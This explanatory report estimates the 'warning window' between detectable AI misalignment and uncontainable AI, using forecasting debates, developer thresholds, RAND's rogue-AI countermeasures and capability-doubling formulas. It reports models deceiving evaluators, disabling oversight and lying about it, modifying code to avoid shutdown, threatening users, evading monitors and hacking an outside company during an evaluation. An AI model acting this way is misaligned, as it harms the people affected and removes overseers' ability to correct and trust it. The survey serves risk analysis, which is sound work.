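# The Interval Between Detectable Misalignment and Uncontainable AI: Models and Estimates

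## What is an AI warning window?

An AI warning window is the time between the first detectable misalignment that could serve as a warning and the first AI capability that people could not contain. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have argued for years over whether such a window will exist and how long it might last. If it lasts several years, developers and governments can study the early failures and change what they build. If it lasts a few weeks, they probably can't do much. There could also be no window, in which case the first failure anyone recognises would already be irreversible.

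### The basic terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes how developers could penalise a model for lying, hoping to make it honest, and instead teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person with bad aims gets a model to help. Many of the disasters people imagine as AI warnings, such as a pandemic that a terrorist engineers with a model's help, would be misuse.

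AI models have already shown mild misalignment. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reports in its *Q&A* (2026) that models in research settings have deceived evaluators and modified code to avoid shutdown. Some of this behaviour has also appeared in products, where people often dismiss it as a glitch.

In AI safety, a warning shot is a failure that falls short of catastrophe and alerts people to the danger of a worse one. A very small example would be a lab noticing that its AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shutting the system down. Writers disagree about how much alarm an event must cause to count as a warning shot. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires only a public display of misalignment that doesn't threaten human survival, while *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot "convincing"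 only if it leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability at important work to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in clock time, calling a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries (recounted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic growth. He called takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a figure of 18 months, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project,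 for the time between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

The warning window can start before takeoff, because a system well below human level can fail in a recognisable way. A fast takeoff can therefore shorten the window without eliminating it.

A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same length of time, called its doubling time. A common AI example is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains how it is measured. METR's researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, fit a curve to the model's chance of success at each length, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on the original task set, the horizon of the best models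 doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in 21 months and to 64 hours in the next 21, so the second increase is eight times as large as the first but takes the same time.

### Why the length matters

A warning helps only if time remains to act on it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis of which events might move governments to act, requires, among other tests, that the event happen while an effective preventive response is still possible. Some warnings might themselves use up the time left to act. A severe pandemic created with AI help could leave governments too busy treating the sick to deal with AI, while work on frontier models continued.

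People may not notice when the deadline passes. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from the point of no return, which people might cross while perfectly content. Reversibility is also the dividing line in IST's five-level severity scale for loss of control. People can still intervene and correct course at level 3, but that ability starts to break down at level 4.

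Acting early also has risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities rise quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. The shorter the window, the less time they have to gather better evidence before they must act.

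*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reduces the timing problem to an inequality,

$$\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response},$$

where $\tau_{\rm AI}$ is the interval between consequential capability changes reaching deployment and $\tau_{\rm response}$ is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. The inequality does not prove that control is slipping. Existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can hold back a release until better safeguards are ready. So a short window is most dangerous where people have prepared nothing in advance.

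### The 2020 exchange

Much of the argument about the window's width goes back to *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a question posted on 26 March 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, asked for examples of events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His own example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but gets no further than North Korea before people stop it.

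Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. He thought the range of capability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried" was very narrow, and that a system within that range would probably realise it was there and wait. The exception he found most plausible was a system with little to gain from waiting, which attempts a takeover with a 1% chance of success and gets part of the way. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

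These two reasons are independent. The first concerns how much capability separates the two levels, and the second concerns how systems behave between them. Even if the levels were far apart, there would be no warnings if every system between them waited to act.

Christiano questioned the claim about the window's width, asking whether Kokotajlo thought it was true of humans. His point seems to be that the range is enormous for humans, since a great many people can commit a frightening crime and almost nobody can conquer a country. He found the claim plausible if the frightening act has to be taking over a country, but not if it only has to kill many people or badly scare those who hear about it. He expected AI employees to embezzle funds, AI assistants to threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers to desert, all at a low base rate with occasional high-profile incidents.

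He also saw maybe a 10–20% chance that every AI system would share the patient aim of taking over the world. He thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the other failures until only the patient, treacherous ones remained. Whether the earlier failures served as a warning would then depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

Kokotajlo conceded that smaller events could easily persuade 10% of sceptics, and said the disagreement was mainly about whether the threshold should be 10% or 50%. He also called his own definition unfair because it counted only single events, when a series of minor ones could have the same effect and was much more likely. But he still thought that persuading half of the sceptics with a single event seemed to require something close to an attempt to take over the world, because a sceptic could dismiss an embezzling AI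 as an isolated case.

Much of the range's narrowness, then, came from the definition of a warning. If only a near-takeover counts, the bottom of the range is almost as high as the top. Counting embezzlement as well makes the bottom much lower, even with the same beliefs about AI.

The underlying factual disagreement is about how much weaker systems can do. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as much impact. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before human-level AI does, and presumably fail in it first too. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison with chimpanzees, which are closely related to humans but far less powerful. He found the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees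 for abilities such as doing science, whereas developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage.

Uneven ability could widen the range by raising its upper end. Another respondent in the 2020 thread imagined an AI that tries to take over the world without understanding that unplugging its machine would stop it. Such a system could do great harm and still fail to take over. *Preparing for a warning shot* cites the same unevenness in current models as one reason the early assumption that there would be no meaningful warnings now looks weaker.

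### Time for the evidence to count

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, expects warnings, as Christiano does. He thinks people will see and correct misaligned bids for power in comparatively weak systems, because these systems are easier to correct and worse at anticipating when they will get caught. But he worries that highly capable, strategically aware agents could follow soon after the first significant warnings, leaving little time for the evidence to affect research and decisions. He notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. Research is slower, so a short window probably hurts the search for a real fix more than the emergency response.

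Carlsmith thinks it overoptimistic to rely on gradual progress to keep misalignment under control. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who reasoned that if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real issue, people should notice it well before things get out of hand. But developers may fix the visible behaviour without changing the underlying aim, and some will press ahead whatever the evidence, for profit or because they judge the risk to be small. Carlsmith compares climate change, where the first greenhouse calculations date from 1896 and emissions have continued for decades after scientists reached a consensus.

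He adds that a system may come to see the benefits of power and the consequences of getting caught through much the same awareness. If it sees both at about the same time, the range could be so narrow that open misbehaviour lasts only briefly or never occurs, even while general capabilities climb slowly.

### Warnings from much weaker systems

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "maybe". It argues that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. Any disaster that serves as a warning would therefore almost necessarily come from a much weaker system.

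People can easily draw the wrong lesson from a weak system's failure. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might respond that the danger was bad users all along, and that they must hurry to build AI for pandemic defence. Harm also doesn't have to grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano and the site both draw on this stretch of evolution but reach opposite conclusions about how much people can learn from weaker systems.

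The site also criticizes how people respond to warnings. In August 2025, it described humanity's response to the warning signs so far as a collective shrug. After the Apollo 1 fire killed its crew in 1967, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and fix them. AI developers, according to the site, retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it.

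Part of this position is close to true by definition, since a system that cannot fail at takeover will not produce a failed takeover. The substantive claim is that visible failures will come from much weaker systems. A warning from such a system leaves more time to respond but is easier to dismiss. The near-takeover Kokotajlo describes would persuade almost anyone, but it might leave almost no time to respond.

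### One number in several disputes

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that takeoff speed underlies a huge range of disagreements about AI risk, including whether to slow development down. The length of the warning window depends on both takeoff speed and the capability gap, which is the distance between the level at which misaligned systems fail recognisably and the level at which nobody can stop them. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a gap of one doubling would give a window of seven months, and a gap of six doublings would give three and a half years.

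Kokotajlo's narrow range, Christiano's objection to it, and the site's phrase "much weaker" are all claims about the size of this gap. Carlsmith's worry about calendar time also depends on how fast AI crosses it. An estimate of the gap would not settle the whole dispute, because even if the gap is wide, AI systems might hide their misbehavior and governments might ignore warnings. Nobody in the 2020 exchange gave a figure for the gap, and "very narrow" could mean one doubling or four. Estimating it requires choosing a measure of capability and marking two levels on it.

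## Which events open and close the window?

Measuring the warning window requires a test for each end. The opening is easier to date than the closing because people can watch a misaligned act happen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, point out that nobody can fully observe loss of control until after it has happened, when it may be too late to prevent the harm. Practical tests for the closing therefore rely on detecting some earlier capability, and writers disagree about which one.

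### Misaligned acts in constructed tests

Researchers often test models for misbehaviour in artificial situations. If misbehaviour there counts as detectable misalignment, the window opened some time ago. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done.

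Sceptics have reasons to discount these results. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real deployments. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. They found two studies of autonomous replication, in which an AI makes and maintains copies of itself, and the results conflicted. Better studies may never be done, because a realistic experiment with the most dangerous abilities could be too dangerous to run.

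Huang and colleagues tried a broader test on 13 models. They scored each model on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so that a model near zero on any of them gets a low combined score. They also ran 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective and a second model, acting as monitor, missed it. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, and at 0.57 in a finer comparison across models and scenarios. But they built the simulated cases from the same 13 traits that went into the score, so it's still unclear how well those traits would predict misbehaviour in the real world.

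### Misaligned acts in real use

Some misaligned acts occur during a developer's own work, without anyone trying to provoke them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which implies that the company knows of some. Outsiders usually hear of such acts only if the developer notices and discloses them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced monitoring for misalignment wherever Astra, an upcoming model, worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Closer monitoring can open the window earlier even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

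In the outside world, the opening date depends on how serious the act has to be. Bengio and colleagues recount that an early version of a leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. Nobody intended that output, so if a threat is enough, this opening also came early. If the model has to do something to people outside the company, a clear case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models being evaluated on a cybersecurity test hacked a real company, the AI model host Hugging Face. Because the hack began in a developer's own evaluation, it also meets the criterion for internal use.

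### Acts that convince decision-makers

The forum proposal's criterion, a majority of policymakers in favour of stopping AI development, is much harder to meet. By late 2026 there was no sign of such a majority. The clearest reactions came from developers. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company that pauses releases can still keep developing models, and company decisions are weak evidence of what legislators want.

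The proposal's author asked one researcher what would change their mind, and the researcher said an AI taking control of a data centre. The author thought that would probably be too late. The proposal also cites a study of people who disagreed about AI risk. The finding most likely to shift their opinions was that an AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown, but even that would raise the sceptics' estimate of the probability of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. Such an AI is already close to what several writers mean by uncontainable.

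### "Loss of control"

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". In February, before the July hack, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low to produce this outcome. They note that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough.

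The "or" in that definition joins two different situations. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response framework on the difference between them, since people can still plan for an extremely costly recovery. The phrase "no clear path to regaining control" in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) probably falls somewhere between the two, because a path can exist before anyone has found it.

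Uuk and colleagues use a much broader definition of loss of control, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An agent that unexpectedly attacks another company arguably meets this definition, even if its developer can switch it off within minutes. The same event could therefore both open and close the window.

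### Developers' thresholds

AI companies publish capability thresholds and commit to stronger safeguards or other measures when a model crosses one. They intend these thresholds to trigger before a disaster, so a model can cross one and still be containable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A model also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. In Fortune's *AI safety experts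 say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026), several experts argued that the company had crossed the line earlier. They said the July hack appeared to show Critical capability, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had better controls.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for loss of control itself. At tier 2, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitors reading its reasoning cannot rule out that it is evading human control. One example of tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is much closer to an uncontainable system than the hacking threshold is, because people are trying to stop the model and failing. OpenAI calls most of these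 tiers exploratory. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used a similar test, based on whether people monitoring a model's output could rule out that it was significantly undermining human control.

Other thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. Such a system may be easy to contain, but its successors could arrive too quickly for people to keep up. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at "doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities", and clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for AI that made researchers more than ten times as fast. These two numbers are not directly comparable because research also depends on computing power, so researchers could work several times faster while overall progress sped up much less. For replication, METR looked for systems that could maintain infrastructure,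 acquire resources and evade shutdown.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration of progress that lasts several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that this would let about three years of progress accumulate before anyone had to stop. Seven months at five times the usual speed would produce 35 months of ordinary progress, so the estimate holds if "several" means seven. The essay proposes instead that developers halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months.

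Crossing a research threshold has fairly modest consequences at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the goals in its published safety roadmap when it reaches its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met this threshold. If meeting the threshold closes the window, then the window has already closed, but Anthropic has not claimed that containment is no longer possible.

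### RAND's study of last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three things the United States might do alone and at short notice to counter a rogue AI. The study assumes that the AI "is or is likely to become globally distributed" and threatens an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are "unlikely to offer reliable or effective solutions".

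The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on. A single detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations, spaced out in time so the atmosphere could recover between them. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.

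Shutting down the Internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the network has so many redundant routes that a shutdown probably wouldn't be complete, and it would cut off services that people need in a crisis. The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue system. Vermeer considers this speculative and notes that people could lose control of these programs too.

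Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or isolating parts of a network, because they lack global reach. Those measures might well stop the same AI a week earlier, when it was still running in one building. In this study, then, containment depends at least as much on where an AI's copies are as on how capable it is.

### Why the closing level moves

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires that an AI have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. People choose the environment, so the capability level that closes the window depends on their choice as well as on the model. The same model might be easy to contain with no network access but hard to contain with administrator rights at a cloud company.

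Suppose $O$ is the opening level and $K$ the closing level, both on the same capability measure. The capability gap in doublings is

$$G = \log_2 \frac{K}{O}.$$

The gap grows by one doubling if better defences double $K$, and shrinks by one doubling if careless access halves it, even though no model has changed.

Identity checks are a small example of a defence that raises $K$. In February 2026, models could not reliably pass the checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers, and an AI would need to pass them as one step in replicating itself. If cloud companies dropped the checks, a weaker model could complete this step. OpenAI's measures for Astra, which include isolated test environments and stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), also raise $K$ because a system would have to be more capable to escape. *Hardening against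 AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses the more ambitious idea of protecting critical infrastructure well enough to withstand a superintelligence.

Other choices lower the closing level, $K$. Vermeer worries most about an AI that is "highly integrated with key systems" and can keep running without human maintainers, so every power company or hospital that hands operations to AI agents may lower $K$ slightly. Releasing a model's weights makes later copies and modifications harder to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

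Defenders also need to find the right hardware. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping an international response. Even if officials are willing to unplug data centres, they can't shut down the system that attacked them without knowing which one it is and where it is running.

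Defences can also improve while AI does, which raises the closing level $K$. If $K$ kept rising as fast as the best models improved, AI would never reach it and the window would stay open. If $K$ rose half as fast, measured in doublings per year, AI would take twice as long to reach it as it would if $K$ were fixed. Estimates that hold $K$ fixed omit both this effect and the possibility that growing dependence on AI lowers $K$.

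### Catastrophe, containment and the point of no return

An AI can be capable of causing a catastrophe and still be easy to contain. In its governance framework, OpenAI counts a single incident as severe harm if it kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. A model could contribute to such an incident and its operator could still delete it the next morning. People would still control AI, even though the deaths could not be undone. The difference is clearer with a pandemic, because the disease would keep spreading after people had switched off every copy of the model that helped design it.

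Conversely, an AI might copy itself onto thousands of scattered computers, where nobody could remove it, yet do very little harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but the outcome would probably be worse than what people could otherwise have had, and it would last indefinitely.

Uuk and colleagues describe a classification, by Stix and colleagues, that treats severity and persistence separately. A deviation is low on both. Bounded loss of control is severe but people can end it, and strict loss of control is severe and persistent. An AI that spread everywhere but did little would be persistent without being severe, so none of the three terms fits it. It still matters for the window, because people who couldn't remove it while it was harmless would have no good way to stop it if its behaviour changed.

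The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer avert a permanent loss of control, whether or not a disaster has happened. It could come before any AI is strong enough to resist a determined shutdown. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they lose the ability to oversee it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Passive loss and loss through disruption might involve no attack and no obvious day on which control ended, so people could keep studying early warnings for months after losing the ability to act on them.

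The point of no return can also come after the closing level, because an AI capable of escaping every available countermeasure may never try. The closing level is therefore a cautious deadline for preventing active takeover, but it could be dangerously late for preventing passive takeover.

### One scale, several windows

The table lists the definitions in rough order of the capability each requires. The order of the middle rows is debatable, since a model could be excellent at hacking and mediocre at research.

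| Definition | Possible use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned act in a constructed test | Opening | Met, using models from mid-2025 or earlier |
| Misaligned act in internal use | Opening | Met by July 2026 |
| Misaligned act that affects outsiders | Opening | Met in July 2026 |
| Critical cyber capability (OpenAI) | Closing | Not ruled out for Astra in August 2026 |
| AI doubles the rate of AI progress (Anthropic) | Closing | Determined met in November 2026, on expected progress |
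| Fivefold acceleration for several months (OpenAI) | Closing | Not reported |
| Model expands against active countermeasures (OpenAI) | Closing | Not reported |
| Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (Bengio and colleagues) | Closing | Not reported |
| Globally distributed rogue AI (Vermeer) | Closing | Not reported |

An act that convinces most policymakers has no fixed place in this order. A frightening failure by a fairly weak system could be enough, or convincing them could require something close to the bottom row.

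Suppose the window opens with an act that harms outsiders and closes with Critical cyber capability. If the experts who spoke to Fortune are right, the July hack both opened and closed the window, so its length was zero. If the window instead closed with OpenAI's August announcement, it lasted a few weeks.

If misbehavior in constructed tests opens the window, it had opened by mid-2025, at least 13 months before the announcement about Astra. At one doubling every seven months, that is nearly two doublings. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition of the closing, the same window was still open in December 2026, after at least 17 months, and nobody knows how much of it remains. If only an act that convinces policymakers can open the window, it hasn't opened yet, although AI has arguably passed two of the developers' thresholds.

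Most of these definitions have no number on any capability measure, so nobody can count the doublings between them directly. One exception is the proposed red line at a two-month time horizon, which is about 330 hours of full-time work. If models first failed recognisably at a one-hour horizon, the gap to that line would be about 8.4 doublings, or nearly five years at seven months per doubling. If an observer waited for a more serious failure at 16 hours, the gap would be 4.4 doublings, or about two and a half years.

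## How do capability doublings translate into time?

If a capability measure doubles at a steady rate, the length of the warning window is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the capability gap. The hard part is choosing values for the doubling time and the number of doublings.

### The window formula

Suppose the best AI system is at the opening level $O$ on the day the window opens, and that its capability doubles every $T$ months. After $t$ months it has reached

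$$C(t) = O \times 2^{t/T}.$$

The window closes when $C(t)$ reaches the closing level $K$. Dividing by $O$ and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the length of the window, $W$:

$$W = T \log_2 \frac{K}{O} = Tn,$$

where $n$ is the capability gap in doublings.

For example, the window could open at a task length of 2 hours and close at 167 hours, which is about one working month. The ratio is 83.5, so the gap is 6.4 doublings. At the long-run trend of one doubling every 7 months, the window lasts 45 months. At 4.3 months per doubling, which METR estimated in January 2026 for models released since 2023, it lasts 27 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the figure from the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it lasts 23 months.

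Both levels are assumptions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. That is close to the assumed opening level, but it doesn't show that recognisable misalignment starts there.

The case for the working month is slightly stronger. Kwa and colleagues chose it as the target for their forecast partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the context of a job as a person does. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI better than most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would surpass humans at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a system with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm. That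 is a reason for caution at one month but weak evidence that containment fails there.

People also need time to respond. The response lag, $L$, runs from a misaligned act to a verified correction, and subtracting it gives the usable window:

$$U = W - L.$$

An illustrative lag of six months shortens the three windows to 39, 21 and 17 months. These are the longest people could wait before starting to respond and still finish in time. The lag uses up 13% of the 45-month window but 26% of the 23-month one, so faster progress reduces the usable time by a larger proportion than it reduces the window. If the lag is longer than the window, $U$ is negative and the correction comes too late. At 3.6 months per doubling, a six-month lag leaves no usable window unless the closing level is at least 3.2 times the opening level.

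Forecasters use the same arithmetic to predict capability at a given date. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she expected in 2026 had apparently happened in the first few weeks. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

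### The cost of a wrong level

If the true closing level is twice the assumed one, the window is one doubling time longer. Halving the closing level or doubling the opening level shortens the window by the same amount. In the example, raising the closing level to two working months, the red line proposed for AI self-improvement, lengthens the window from 45 to 52 months at the slowest rate and from 23 to 27 months at the fastest.

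An error in the doubling time $T$ usually matters more than an error in the closing level. Halving $T$ halves the window, while the closing level would have to fall from 167 hours to 18 to have the same effect. Someone who is unsure of both numbers by a factor of two should probably refine the estimate of the doubling time first.

A measurement error that shifts both capability levels by the same factor leaves their ratio, and therefore the window, unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human completion times behind METR's estimates. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If it affected only one level, the gap would change by 1.2 doublings, which is about eight months at the slowest doubling rate and four at the fastest.

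Researchers can measure the opening level, the horizon of a model that misbehaves, but the closing level is more likely to be a judgement about what an AI could do in the real world. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with horizons for work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the opening level is two hours on a benchmark and the closing level is a month of messy company work, the gap could be 11.4 doublings instead of 6.4. At 3.6 months each, the window would be 41 months instead of 23. This assumes a constant ratio between the two kinds of horizon, but Naam finds that the ratio is growing.

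The number of doublings also depends on the success rate required. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI can do a task 80% of the time two doublings after it can do it half the time, or 14 months later on the long-run trend. Requiring 80% success at the capability level that closes the interval, but only 50% at the level that opens it, therefore adds two doublings to the gap between them. An AI with only one chance to escape might need a much higher success rate, but Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure time horizons confidently at 95%.

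### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The basic formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Under superexponential growth, each one takes less time than the one before. If the first takes $T$ months and the shrink ratio is $r$, the second takes $Tr$, the third takes $Tr^2$, and so on:

$$W = T + Tr + Tr^2 + \dots + Tr^{n-1}.$$

Multiplying this sum by $r$ and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and a final $Tr^n$. That leaves $W(1-r) = T(1-r^n)$, so

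$$W = T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}.$$

The formula also gives a smooth estimate when $n$ is not a whole number. The table applies both formulas to the gap from 2 to 167 hours, again with a six-month lag.

| First doubling | Shrink ratio | Window | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1 | 45 months | 39 months |
| 4.3 months | 1 | 27 months | 21 months |
| 3.6 months | 1 | 23 months | 17 months |
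| 3.6 months | 0.9 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 0.8 | 14 months | 8 months |

A shrink ratio of 0.9 cuts the doubling time from 3.6 months to 2.1 by the sixth doubling. Shrinking doubling times also make the closing level less important. Doubling that level adds 3.6 months to the window under steady growth, but only 1.8 months when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.9 months when $r$ is 0.8. A factor-of-two error in the opening level still changes the window by a whole early doubling, when doublings are longest.

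Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used a ratio of 0.9 and a first doubling of 4.5 months in one version of the model behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They chose a ratio below 1 because they thought going from one-month to two-month tasks might take less AI progress than going from one hour to two. Lifland put 45% on shrinking doublings, 45% on steady ones, and 10% on each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. In that slowing case $r$ is 1.1, and a first doubling of 3.6 months would make the window in the example 30 months. Whether doublings are in fact shrinking is an empirical question.

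### The limit on the total time

When $r$ is below 1, $r^n$ approaches zero as the number of doublings grows, and the window approaches

$$W_{\max} = \frac{T}{1-r}.$$

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, this limit is 36 months when each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, and 18 months when the ratio is 0.8. The window cannot last longer than the limit, however high the capability level that closes it. At a ratio of 0.8, the horizon would reach a working month after 14 months, a 2,000-hour working year after 16, and an 80,000-hour career after a little over 17. Infinitely many further doublings would follow in the remaining 18 days.

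Shrinking doubling times can hide large disagreements about the closing level. Lifland thought that an AI able to replace a company's best programmers would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic said a month and a half. Those thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, so AI would reach them 28 months apart if every doubling took 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, as they assume, and the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the gap is less than eight months. Their curve reaches infinity 45 months after its start in March 2025, so it passes every threshold by the end of 2028, even before they add any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

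No real process can complete an infinite number of doublings in a finite time. At a ratio of 0.8, the 31st doubling would take about three hours. Developers still have to wait months for a large training run to finish, and new chips need complicated factories, according to a review of takeoff models on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Even the 14-month window in the table requires a sixth doubling in about five weeks. That may be possible if developers overlap their training runs or find improvements that don't require a new run, but it already makes a constant ratio less plausible.

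The time horizon itself could still become infinite. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues for superexponential growth on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, so the trend must at some point rise sharply. Under METR's definition, a system has an infinite horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks of any length. Its abilities would still be finite, but task length would no longer be a useful measure of them.

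### Davidson's compute-gap model

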